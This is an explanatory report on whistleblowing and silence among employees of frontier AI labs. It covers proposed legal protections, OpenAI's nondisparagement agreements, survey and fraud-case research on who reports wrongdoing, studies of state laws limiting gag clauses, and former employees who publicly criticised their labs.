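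The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would set a lower threshold by protecting AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and 22 groups endorsed it in a letter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee and had advanced no further by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither version had become law by late August.

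Even if Congress passes the bill, the public may not hear much more from lab employees. The bill covers warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or an employee's own boss, but probably not warnings posted on X. Employees who can safely tell the government might also be less inclined to go to the press. To get a remedy under the bill, an employee must show that the company retaliated, which is hard when the company gives another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

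### How many people the agreements silenced

The contracts show what OpenAI could threaten to do to former employees, but not how many would have criticised the company if free to. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated in 2024 that more than 500 former employees might have signed them, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. Because so few had reported this, the post concluded that OpenAI had probably not sent the release emails to everyone.

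Piper was confident that OpenAI had released people widely. All of the roughly half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release later told her that they had been released, and many others told her the same. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received an email. Most of those released had made no public comment. Hilton suggested that some still worried about their legal position or were taking time to decide what to say, while others wanted to avoid controversy or did not want to criticise their former employer.

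The clause also affected signers differently. Barnes signed it but assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She was influenced more by wanting a reputation for keeping agreements, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. The person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 would not even mention the clause without permission. Hilton thought some signers might never have noticed it.

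Barnes believed that other pressures discouraged criticism on safety more than nondisparagement clauses did, and removing a clause leaves those pressures in place. She put confidentiality agreements first, because they cover anything an employee observed inside the company. Labs could also become less willing to collaborate with a critic on research, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. Many researchers also wanted to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

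The contract's wording does not show how many people the clause silenced, because that depends on how many would otherwise have criticised OpenAI in public. If 500 people signed, the clause silenced at most 10 of them at a rate of 2 percent, and at most 100 at a rate of 20 percent.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell which former employees had signed the agreement, so even those who had not signed came under doubt. The forum post named former OpenAI employees who had moved into AI policy and safety testing, and asked how the public could trust their judgment of the company if they might have promised not to criticise it. Three of those originally named, including Geoffrey Irving, the research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, replied that they had not signed.

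## Field studies of which employees report wrongdoing

Researchers have studied silence in other workplaces by asking thousands of employees whether they had seen wrongdoing and what they did about it. Much of this work follows *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), which models the choices of employees who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing, and how their employers react. Near and Miceli define a whistleblower as any current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to stop them. An employee who reports such practices to a manager therefore counts, and most of the whistleblowers in these studies never spoke to a journalist.

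### How many people report what they see

The most useful surveys cover a whole workforce, because they also reach people who saw something and kept quiet. For *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals over dismissals and retaliation, wrote to a random sample of almost 72,000 federal employees in 2010. About 42,000 replied. In the previous year, 11.1 percent of them had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency or obtained direct evidence of it. Of these observers, 35 percent did not report it. The others could name everyone they had told:

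| Whom they told | Share of observers |
|---|---|
| A co-worker | 35.9% |
| Their immediate supervisor | 33.4% |
| A family member or friend | 20.5% |
| A higher-level supervisor | 19.9% |
| The agency's inspector general | 5.1% |
| Congress | 1.8% |
| The news media | 0.6% |

Many of these people told only a colleague or a relative, so the share who reported wrongdoing to anyone able to stop it must be lower than 65 percent. At the same rates, a company with Anthropic's 5,300 employees would have about 590 who saw wrongdoing in a year, about 380 who told someone, and three or four who told the media. This is only a rough guide, since journalists are much more interested in hearing from an AI researcher than from a clerk who noticed a wasteful contract.

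Surveys of company employees find broadly similar reporting rates. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025) covers more than 2,800 US employees. In 2023, 46 percent had observed misconduct, and 64 percent of those had reported it, down from 75 percent in 2017. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) draws on 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies and puts the share who report at half. Ethisphere sells ethics services to companies, and its sample may not be typical.

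The share of employees who notice wrongdoing varies much more, probably because surveys count different things. The Institute of Business Ethics found that 25 percent of 12,000 employees in 16 countries had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity in the past year, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). That is twice the federal figure and about half the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's.

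In an earlier international survey by the Initiative, the share of people who reported misconduct they saw also varied by country, from 37 percent in Russia to 82 percent in India, according to PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey*. India also had the highest rate of retaliation, 74 percent, so fear of punishment cannot be the only thing that keeps people quiet.

Many employees who don't report wrongdoing expect a report to achieve nothing. In 1983, 69 percent of federal employees who knew of misconduct did not report it, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Of those, 53 percent said they thought nobody would correct the problem, which was the most common reason.

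### Employees who exposed large frauds

Even a survey of 42,000 people finds only a few dozen who went to the press. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started instead with frauds that were already public. They used shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that looked frivolous, to identify 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They then read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed the fraud.

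The company's own management or board exposed the wrongdoing in 64 cases. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152 cases, or 17 percent, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 16, and the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed 10.

The employees' true share may be higher. When a newspaper broke a story without citing a source, Dyck and colleagues credited the newspaper, although an employee might have tipped it off. They also credited whoever started the chain of events, who was not always the person the public remembers. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, who became famous as the whistleblower.

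Employees came forward more often where they stood to gain money. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. The law matters a lot in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41 percent), compared with 19 of 135 in other industries (14 percent). Whistleblowers in three of the cases received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

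The healthcare sample is small, at seventeen cases, but the difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for industry regulation and the number of management layers. A lab employee who warns that an AI model is dangerous can expect no such reward if the model is legal.

### What happened to them

In 82 percent of the cases where the public learned the employee's name, the employee lost the job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. This figure is based on about 17 people, and not all of them suffered ordinary retaliation. Weston Smith, a HealthSouth vice president, received a 27-month sentence. Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of the telecoms company ICG, forced it to reveal its problems, resigned, and was running another company within a year.

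The figure also leaves out people who stayed anonymous. The paper's list of cases includes ten of these, more than half of them groups, such as an airline's unionised mechanics or a retailer's accounting staff. Anonymity may have protected some of them.

Federal employees fared better. In 2010, about a third of those whose agencies knew they had made a report perceived reprisals or threats, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Another 44 percent said nothing happened to them, and 7 percent received credit from management. In 1980, 55 percent said nothing happened and 11 percent received credit, as the Board reported in *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984).

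Part of the gap between a third and 82 percent comes from differences in what people reported and to whom. The federal employees had mostly told someone inside their own agencies about waste or a broken rule. The frauds in the other study were large scandals, and the companies' share prices fell by a fifth on average in the two days around their exposure.

The federal survey also missed many of the people who suffered most, because the Board sampled current employees. Someone fired for making a report could appear only after getting the job back or finding another federal job. Dyck and colleagues saw a different gap in their own evidence, because people who expected the worst treatment probably never spoke. What happened to the whistleblowers may therefore understate what their silent colleagues would have faced.

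An employee who publicly accuses a frontier lab of misconduct is probably more like the whistleblowers in the fraud cases than like a federal employee who tells a supervisor about waste.

### What people say they would do

People who have seen serious wrongdoing are hard to find, so many researchers describe an imaginary case to students or employees and ask what they would do. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, totaling 18,781 people, to check how well such answers match real behavior. Personal characteristics, conditions at work and the type of wrongdoing were all more strongly related to what people said they would do than to what people had done.

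They also found, to their surprise, that people were more willing to say they would report a wrongdoer they were close to. It is much easier to say you would report a friend in an imagined case than to report a real one. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that researchers had repeated the worry about imaginary cases for years but had done little to test it since 2005.

Employees may also understate in surveys how much money would influence their decision to report wrongdoing. In the federal survey, 97 percent of employees said that a danger to people's lives would be important in deciding whether to report something, and only 16 percent said the same of a cash award. Yet employees exposed about three times as large a share of frauds in healthcare, where they could win large awards, as elsewhere. The two groups differ in many ways, and a typical government award is far less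 than $35 million. But people may also dislike admitting that money would sway them, or may not know that it would until somebody offers it.

So if 90 percent of a lab's employees told a pollster they would go public about a serious danger, outsiders should expect far fewer to do it.

### Whether stock options buy silence

An employee who owns part of a company may lose money by exposing its problems. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. According to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), the study covered 784 shareholder lawsuits over alleged misreporting at 663 US companies between 1996 and 2011, with a control group of companies that faced no such allegations.

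When bad news lowers a company's share price, employees' stock options lose a larger fraction of their value than ordinary shares do. Suppose an employee has options to buy 10,000 shares at $20 each, and the shares now trade at $50. Using the options and selling the shares would make a profit of $300,000. If the employee exposes a fraud and the price drops by a fifth, to $40, the profit falls to $200,000. The employee loses a third of the money, while a colleague who owns ordinary shares loses a fifth.

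According to Posner (2016), companies in the study granted their ordinary employees options over an average of 2.49 percent of the company's shares while they were misreporting, compared with 1.62 percent at the control companies. Misreporting companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted 1.37 percent, compared with 2.44 percent where nobody did.

The comparison with the control group is weak evidence that companies were trying to buy silence. The misreporting companies were already granting 2.17 percent before the misreporting began, so well over half of the gap already existed. Young, fast-growing companies often pay their staff in options to save cash, and they may also be under more pressure to exaggerate their results.

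The comparison among misreporting companies is more direct evidence of whether options keep employees quiet, but industry differences could explain part of the result. The study counts False Claims Act lawsuits as whistleblowing, and employees can bring these only when the company has defrauded the government. If hospital chains, which often bill the government, grant fewer options than software companies, companies with small grants will have more whistleblowers even if options don't keep anyone quiet. Adjusting for industry would reduce this problem but might not remove it.

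Rajgopal told the press that "Companies compensate you for not speaking up," but the paper is more cautious and describes its evidence as circumstantial, because employees' motives cannot be observed. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, agreed and found the evidence puzzling in several respects.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that owning shares encourages employees to expose fraud. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that it might, because shareholders benefit in the long run if someone stops a fraud before it grows. But when Dyck and colleagues counted employees with large option holdings among the people with a financial stake in exposing fraud, this stake still did not help to explain who exposed it.

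A later study found that outside monitors seem to pay more attention to a company's financial reporting when ordinary employees receive a lot of equity (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, 2019). If so, some companies with large equity grants may have few whistleblowers because outside monitors find the problems first.

Employees who would lose a lot from a fall in the share price are probably somewhat less willing to expose accounting fraud. The evidence that companies grant stock options to discourage such reports is much weaker.

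At an AI lab, the effect would depend on what the employee wanted to say. Proof of fraud could reduce the company's value, but a warning that AI might be catastrophic may not, since Anthropic's own prospectus contains one. The prospect of losing unvested shares or access to a share sale probably deters employees with such warnings more than a fall in the company's value does, and both depend more on the company than on the market.

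### Complaints inside the company and departures

Some employees spoke up at Wells Fargo, where 5,300 employees were involved in a scandal over fake customer accounts. The Los Angeles Times published employees' accounts of the bank's sales pressure in 2013, and former employees told CNN in 2016 that the bank had fired them after they called its ethics hotline. Yet Athens CEO quoted Rajgopal, an expert on whistleblowing, as saying that no one had spoken up. If an expert could overlook these employees, ordinary newspaper readers probably will too.

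Other unhappy employees stop complaining long before they resign. Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008), in *Quitting before leaving*, surveyed 499 managers at a restaurant chain. Those with worse relationships with their bosses were more likely to be thinking of leaving, and those who were thinking of leaving suggested fewer improvements. So a lab may be telling the truth when it says a public critic never raised concerns internally, but this would not show that the critic invented the concerns later.

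In *When does voice lead to exit?* (2013), a study of restaurants, McClean, Burris and Detert found that speaking up was more likely to be followed by staff turnover where managers were unwilling or unable to change things.

If AI labs are similar, former employees' accounts could heavily overrepresent people whose objections failed. Suppose ten people in each of two teams object to a rushed safety test. One manager delays the release, and one objector leaves within a year. The other manager ignores the objections, and five leave. If all six are equally likely to speak publicly, on average five-sixths of the accounts will describe the second team.

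Employees are not always frank when companies ask why they are leaving. Zarandona and Camuso (1985), in *A study of exit interviews*, compared the reasons employees gave on leaving with those they gave 18 months later. The share blaming pay and benefits fell from 38 to 12 percent, while the share blaming their supervisors rose from 4 to 24 percent.

Departing employees may need a reference, so they may cite pay in exit interviews because it is more polite than blaming a manager. The answers they give later are not necessarily true, since some may have revised their memories after talking to former colleagues. Still, a lab that relies on exit interviews will probably underestimate how many people left because of their managers.

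### Disgruntled or committed employees

In field surveys, employees who reported wrongdoing have tended to be more senior and better at their jobs than those who saw it and did nothing, although the differences vary from study to study. Near and Miceli (1996), in *Whistle-Blowing*, reviewed the evidence for two beliefs and concluded that both were largely myths: that whistleblowers are "crackpots" and that most of them suffer retaliation.

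Seniority plausibly predicts who reports wrongdoing. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's suggestion that older, longer-serving and higher-ranking employees are more likely to have the commitment and power to speak up instead of leaving. Financial analysts show a similar pattern. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, half of the analysts who exposed frauds had already been named on a list of the industry's stars, compared with about a tenth of the other analysts who covered the same companies. People with a strong reputation are more credible and can more easily find another job.

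The employees who exposed large frauds had more mixed motives. Dyck and colleagues list vengeance as a possible motive for three of them. About a third may have wanted to avoid legal trouble themselves, and 29 percent of the cases with named employees involved a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal. It was often unclear whether the company fired these employees for complaining internally or they exposed the fraud in response to being fired.

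The same person can be committed at first and disgruntled later. An engineer might report a problem out of loyalty, see managers ignore it, miss a promotion and then call a journalist. By then, the company could truthfully call the engineer bitter. People who complain only to their managers are probably more like the committed employee, and people who appear in newspapers have had more time and reason to become angry.

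An accusation made for selfish reasons can still be true. Dyck and colleagues tested whether large potential rewards in healthcare had led to more frivolous lawsuits. They classified 13 of 30 shareholder suits against healthcare companies (43%) as frivolous, compared with 272 of 471 against other companies (58%). This evidence is indirect because shareholders, rather than employees, brought the suits, but it does not support the idea that rewards mainly attract liars.

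### Disputes about future risk

Nearly all these studies concern things that have already gone wrong, such as fraud or waste. Only 4.6 percent of the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing said the most serious case was a danger to public health or safety. At AI labs, much of the dispute is about whether a legal product will cause terrible harm in a few years.

The federal survey suggests how this might affect people's willingness to speak. The Board asked employees what would influence their decision about whether to report wrongdoing if they saw it. Of those surveyed, 74 percent would be concerned about having enough proof, 58 percent would worry that the event might not count as wrongdoing, and 54 percent would be influenced by a belief that nobody would stop it. Only 37 percent would worry about suspension, demotion or dismissal.

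A researcher who thinks next year's model could be catastrophic cannot prove it and may not be able to point to any rule the company has broken, so they might stay silent even if fully protected from retaliation. But almost everyone in the survey said that a threat to people's lives would matter to them, and someone who believes millions of lives are at stake may speak on much weaker evidence than an accountant would want. The survey also asked about an imaginary case, so its answers are at best a rough guide to what lab employees will do.

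It is also unclear whom to count as an observer of future risk. When a company falsifies its accounts, a minority of employees see the false figures, and researchers can ask how many of them made a report. At a lab, thousands of employees know roughly the same facts about where AI is heading but disagree about what they mean. While an accountant who stays silent about false invoices is withholding information, an engineer who stayed silent after Jacob Coxon's resignation may simply have thought Coxon was wrong. Outsiders therefore cannot use the 64 percent figure for US employees who report misconduct to estimate how many lab employees privately share a critic's fears.

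The studies are more useful for judging accusations about specific events. If a lab skips a safety test it promised to run, some employees will know and there will probably be documents. Most of them will likely tell a colleague, a manager or nobody, and very few will tell a journalist.

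## What happens when the cost of speaking changes

Surveys and fraud cases show who reported wrongdoing, but not how many more people would have reported it if speaking had been safer. Researchers can estimate this better when a government changes the risks of speaking for many workers at once. Most of their studies use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in places that passed a new law with the change over the same period in places that did not. If both groups were following parallel trends before the law, any gap that opens afterwards is probably the law's effect.

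### Reviews after three states limited gag clauses

After the #MeToo movement, three US states limited what employers could make workers keep quiet about. California's law took effect in January 2019, New Jersey's in March 2019 and Illinois's in January 2020. California's law covered any unlawful act in the workplace, while the other two covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. Employers could still protect trade secrets. Studies of these laws use "NDA" for both nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements, so "gag clause" here means either kind.

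Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, examined how the laws affected reviews on Glassdoor, where current and former employees anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. The average rating fell by about 6 percent, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent. Reviewers wrote about 8 percent more under "Cons" but the same amount under "Pros". This difference is consistent with an effect of the laws, because gag clauses discourage criticism but not praise. If reviewers had simply become more talkative, they would probably have written more under "Pros" as well.

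These effects are smaller than the percentages may suggest. The average rating was about 3.5 stars, so a 6 percent fall is about 0.2 stars. An earlier draft, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), reports that only 1.9 percent of reviews used words related to harassment, such as "bully" or "threaten". An increase of about a quarter brings that to roughly 2.4 percent.

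The three states also passed other measures against harassment, such as new training rules, which could have affected ratings. To isolate the effect of the gag clauses, the draft compared industries within each state. About 70 percent of workers in finance said they had an NDA, compared with 41 percent in construction. If the clauses had been holding back bad reviews, the new laws should have lowered ratings more in finance than in construction. Ratings fell more in the industries with more NDAs, and the same gap did not appear in other states.

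The draft's figures also give a rough idea of how much the laws changed speaking rates. The whole sample had 44 one-star reviews for every 100 five-star reviews, and the laws' estimated effect would raise that to about 60. If the workplaces did not change, the odds of hearing from a very unhappy employee rather than a very happy one rose by about a third. That is modest compared with the invented lab, where worried employees were 21 times as likely to speak as contented ones.

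Part of the increase came from people being franker. Among people who had written more than one review, ratings fell by about 11 percent. Although 91 percent of the sample was first-time reviewers, this drop suggests that gag clauses also soften what people say when they do speak. A mildly critical post by a former lab employee may therefore come from someone with much harsher views.

Ratings fell mainly at employers that already had low ratings. Limiting gag clauses changes little where staff have few complaints. At bad employers, the clauses had suppressed more complaints, but some still got through, so these employers already looked worse than others, though not by enough. After the laws, the range of ratings among employers in the same labor market widened. Public accounts from two labs with gag clauses might likewise rank the labs correctly but understate the difference between them.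 The evidence that the fall was concentrated at low-rated employers is weaker than the evidence for the overall fall, because the 2022 draft reported more negative reviews at employers with above-average ratings.

Some evidence suggests that ratings did not fall because workplaces got worse. In *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used laws that 13 states passed between 2018 and 2020 to compare sites of the same company in different states. At the sites in those 13 states, working conditions improved on measures such as injuries and safety violations, and employers filled vacancies faster. The paper is an early draft, but if its findings are right, employees were complaining more while their workplaces were getting better.

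Reviewers also became less afraid of being identified. After the laws, those who gave three stars or fewer were about 23 percent less likely to hide their job title, according to Sockin and colleagues' draft. A change to Glassdoor's review form probably does not explain this result. The form changed in December 2018, just before California's law took effect, and people hid their titles less often from then on, but the change had similar effects in all the groups of states and industries.

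Many workers may never have heard of the laws. According to the draft, news coverage of NDAs in the three states peaked in the year before the laws took effect. Accounting for this coverage reduced the laws' estimated effect on ratings by 20 percent and on hidden job titles by 27 percent. So publicity about gag clauses may also have encouraged some people to speak.

Silence can also harm the people who agree to it. The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) described research on California's STAND Act, which bars settlements from requiring secrecy about sexual assault, harassment or sex discrimination. Survivors who had to stay silent reported isolation, fear of enforcement and difficulty finding jobs.

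California's protections for employee speech did not stop OpenAI from putting a lifelong ban on criticism in its exit agreement. The state extended them to severance agreements in 2022, but they cover only statements about unlawful conduct.

### Newspapers and regulators

Talking to a journalist is riskier than posting an anonymous review. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) studied business coverage of 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021. The average company was the subject of 3.9 articles a quarter. After the three state laws, companies based in those states received about 0.24 more articles a quarter than similar companies elsewhere, or roughly one more a year.

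The extra articles covered subjects such as lawsuits, crime and corporate social responsibility. Financial coverage did not change, which makes sense because the laws did not free employees to discuss confidential financial information. The share of non-financial articles with a negative tone rose by one percentage point, and the positive share did not clearly change.

The evidence that employees were behind the extra coverage is weaker than the evidence that coverage increased. Holstead and colleagues searched the articles for signs that a journalist had spoken to an employee or an anonymous source. Such articles increased by only 0.015 per company per quarter, or about one extra article per company every 17 years. That is about a sixteenth of the total increase. The search may have missed employees who gave a journalist a tip without being quoted, but it also counted anonymous sources who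 worked somewhere else.

Almost all the extra non-financial coverage went to companies with large workforces and to those that journalists already wrote about often. An employer with thousands of staff has more trouble identifying who talked, and its problems are more newsworthy. OpenAI and Anthropic are both large and often in the news. But if only a dozen people know about a particular safety test, having 5,000 other employees at the company does little to hide the source.

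Gag clauses also seem to discourage reports to the government. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that in states that restricted NDAs, the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, carried out significantly more inspections in response to whistleblowers. Sockin and colleagues had estimated a 43 percent increase in inspections prompted by complaints, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. They also estimated that sexual harassment complaints to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26 percent. That estimate is weaker than their results for reviews, because they had no data by industry and women's complaints had begun rising before the laws.

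So even a clause that expressly allows people to contact the government, as OpenAI's did, may discourage them from doing so. If so, a contract's wording doesn't reliably show what it stops people from saying.

Complaints can also move between channels. According to deHaan and colleagues' summary, Koenraadt and colleagues (2025) found that Glassdoor reviews about safety reduced the number of OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers, although employers did not improve their safety measures. Someone counting only reports to the regulator would have thought those workplaces were getting safer. A fall in public criticism of an AI lab might similarly mean that employees had started complaining to the government instead.

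Companies may also respond to such laws by changing whom they hire. Chen, Ma and Zhang, in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, used LinkedIn data on more than 50,000 startups and found that the startups hired about 8 percent fewer women after states weakened NDAs in harassment cases. The drop was mostly among junior women and at small or male-dominated startups. A lab that could no longer silence critics might likewise avoid hiring people who seemed likely to criticize it. Fewer of its employees would then speak out, even if its conduct stayed the same.

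### The cost of losing a job

Employees may keep quiet because of contracts, but also because they fear losing their jobs. Unemployment benefits reduce the income they would lose. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that large increases in these benefits led employees to make more safety complaints to the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were justified. The effects were largest at companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

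Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied harassment complaints after North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance program by half following the Great Recession. Researchers can't count the complaints that people decided not to file, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the quality of the ones people did file. If complaining becomes riskier, people with weak evidence should be the first to give up, which leaves a higher share of strong cases. This *selectivity*, as they called it, rose by more than 30 percent after the cut.

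Suppose 100 employees suffer harassment, and 40 of them have strong evidence. At first, half of each group complains, giving 20 strong complaints and 30 weak ones. After a benefit cut, 16 people with strong evidence and 14 with weak evidence complain. The total has dropped from 50 complaints to 30, while the share backed by strong evidence has risen from 40 percent to 53 percent. Someone who saw only the complaints might conclude that harassment had become rarer and that the remaining accusers were more reliable.

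Dahl and Knepper found a smaller effect when jobs became scarcer in general. The share of complaints with merit rose by 0.5 to 0.7 percent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, and by more in industries that employed more men. They assume that harassment did not become more severe. This could be wrong if managers behave worse when they know their staff would struggle to find other jobs, because the share of complaints with merit would then rise even if victims were just as willing to report.

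Unemployment benefits are trivial compared with an AI researcher's salary, so savings or a job offer from a rival would do more to make it easier to speak publicly. But the reasoning about selectivity still applies. If everyone who criticises a lab in public has a senior position and good documents, outsiders have reason to trust them, and also some reason to suspect that junior colleagues with weaker evidence are keeping quiet.

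### People who have no reason to write

People who are free to speak and have nothing to fear may still not bother. Glassdoor deals with this by limiting how many reviews visitors can read until they contribute one of their own, a policy it calls "give to get". Some people who write reviews to get access would otherwise have written nothing.

Marinescu, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, studied what voluntary reviews leave out by using Glassdoor's give-to-get policy, under which people write a review in return for access. The published version, *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, reports that these reviews were less extreme than voluntary ones. Andrew Chamberlain, Glassdoor's chief economist, analyzed more than 116,000 reviews from 2013 to 2016 in *Give to Get* (2017). The policy made one-star reviews 3.6 percentage points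 less likely, according to HRreview's *Give to Get Policy Leads to More Balanced Company Ratings, Claims Glassdoor*. Glassdoor had an interest in showing that its reviews were balanced.

Glassdoor's data cannot show what all employees think, and people who want to read reviews may differ from those who volunteer them. Marinescu and colleagues therefore also ran a randomized experiment on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants who could choose whether to review their employer gave a different spread of ratings from those who had to. Paying people relatively well to write a review reduced the difference, as did appealing to their wish to help others.

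Even if AI labs removed every gag clause, many employees with moderate opinions might still not speak publicly. An engineer who thinks the lab handles safety fairly well, apart from two rushed launches, has little reason to publish that. Stronger legal protection would mainly help people who already wanted to speak.

### OpenAI's release of its former employees

In May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from their nondisparagement agreements. Like the state laws, this made speaking less risky for a large group at once, but it is a much weaker test. It had no comparison group, and it came within a week of Vox's revelations and Sam Altman's apology, so the scandal itself could have caused any increase in criticism.

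The number of people is also too small. Suppose 500 former employees had signed, and ten of them would have criticised OpenAI publicly in an ordinary year. A 24 percent increase, like the one in Glassdoor reviews mentioning harassment, would add two or three critics. A count that averages ten often varies by three from year to year by chance, so even a real effect of this size would be hard to notice.

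*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) lists five publicly reported releases among more than 500 possible signers, but this does not settle the matter either. The post was online within nine days of the release, and its count is not a direct measure of willingness to criticise, because someone could announce their release without having any complaint, or criticise the company without mentioning the release.

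The post proposed a way for the public to learn who was still under a gag clause. Some companies publish a *warrant canary*, a statement that the government has never secretly forced them to hand over customer data. If the government later does so, they remove the statement, which warns the public without breaking the secrecy order. Similarly, former OpenAI employees who were free to criticise the company could say so on a public list. If Bob and Joe said they had been released and Alice did not, her silence would be more noticeable.

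Silence helps identify who is still under the clause only if most people who are free to speak do so. Suppose OpenAI had released 450 of 500 signers and 50 were still under the clause. If five of the released employees say they were released, 50 of the 495 silent people, or 10.1 percent, are still under the clause. An outsider would have guessed 10 percent before anyone spoke, so any one person's silence is almost no evidence. If 360 of the released employees say so, 50 of the 140 silent people are still under the clause, which is more than a third.

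Commenters on the post pointed to continuing confidentiality duties, uncertainty about whether people could mention the release, and the labs' informal power. Beth Barnes ranked informal power among the strongest deterrents to safety criticism. She thought a lab might enforce its confidentiality policies more strictly against a critic than against others, or lie to its staff about the critic's conduct.

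Barnes also liked an idea from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, that would make it easier for current employees to speak. A lab would mark some of its public statements as "underlined", and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions, which the public would see next to the statement. She thought this would suit promises to pause development once a model reached a certain level of capability. The scheme would lower the risk of speaking and give employees with moderate views something small and specific to respond to, so an engineer who would never write an essay about the company might still correct a false statement.

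## Former employees who criticised the labs

A few former employees do criticise their labs in public, despite gag clauses and the other pressures to keep quiet. Doctors call a collection of cases like this, with no comparison group, a *case series*. If ten patients develop a rash after taking a new drug, their doctors have a reason to look into it, but they can't say how common the rash is without knowing how many people took the drug. The main public critics who left frontier labs between 2024 and 2026 are a case series too:

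| Date of criticism | Who | Lab | Role | Time at the lab | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Led the superalignment team | About 3 years | Products had taken priority over safety |
| June 2024 | Right to Warn letter: 8 former and 5 current employees | OpenAI (11), Google DeepMind (2) | Various | Various | Labs have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and staff cannot warn the public |
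| April 2025 | Group of former employees | OpenAI | Various | Various | The planned restructuring would betray the company's charitable purpose |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Led safeguards research | Since 2023 | Staff face constant pressure to set aside their values |
| February 2026 | A researcher | OpenAI | Research | – | Ethical concerns |
| June 2026 | René Mayrhofer | Google | Director of Android platform security | – | Google let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work |
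| July 2026 | Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | Research scientist | Since 2025 or earlier | Google broke its promises on weapons and surveillance |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Pre-training researcher | 4 months at Anthropic | Both labs are racing to build superintelligence and gambling with people's lives |

Excluding the 2025 letter, which Fortune covered, the table lists 14 former employees. Nine had worked at OpenAI, three at Google or Google DeepMind, and two had most recently worked at Anthropic.

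The real number is higher, because nobody keeps a register of such people. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over Google's deal with the Pentagon that April, but the table includes only two. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, called Coxon's resignation at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. His list omits the Right to Warn letter and the Google resignations but includes Ilya Sutskever, who is hard to classify because, according to Piper, he still had a mutual nondisparagement agreement with OpenAI.

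### The Right to Warn letter

The letter that Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024 is the best small example of how leaving affects who speaks by name. Its 13 signers were:

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
| Current OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Former Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Current Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |

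Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names, compared with one of the five current employees, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Most of the signers came from OpenAI, yet none of its current employees signed by name. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with people becoming much more willing to speak openly after they leave.

The letter appeared 12 days after OpenAI released most former employees from their nondisparagement agreements. The release may have encouraged some of them to sign the letter, but it can't explain why Daniel Kokotajlo signed, since he had refused to sign the agreement.

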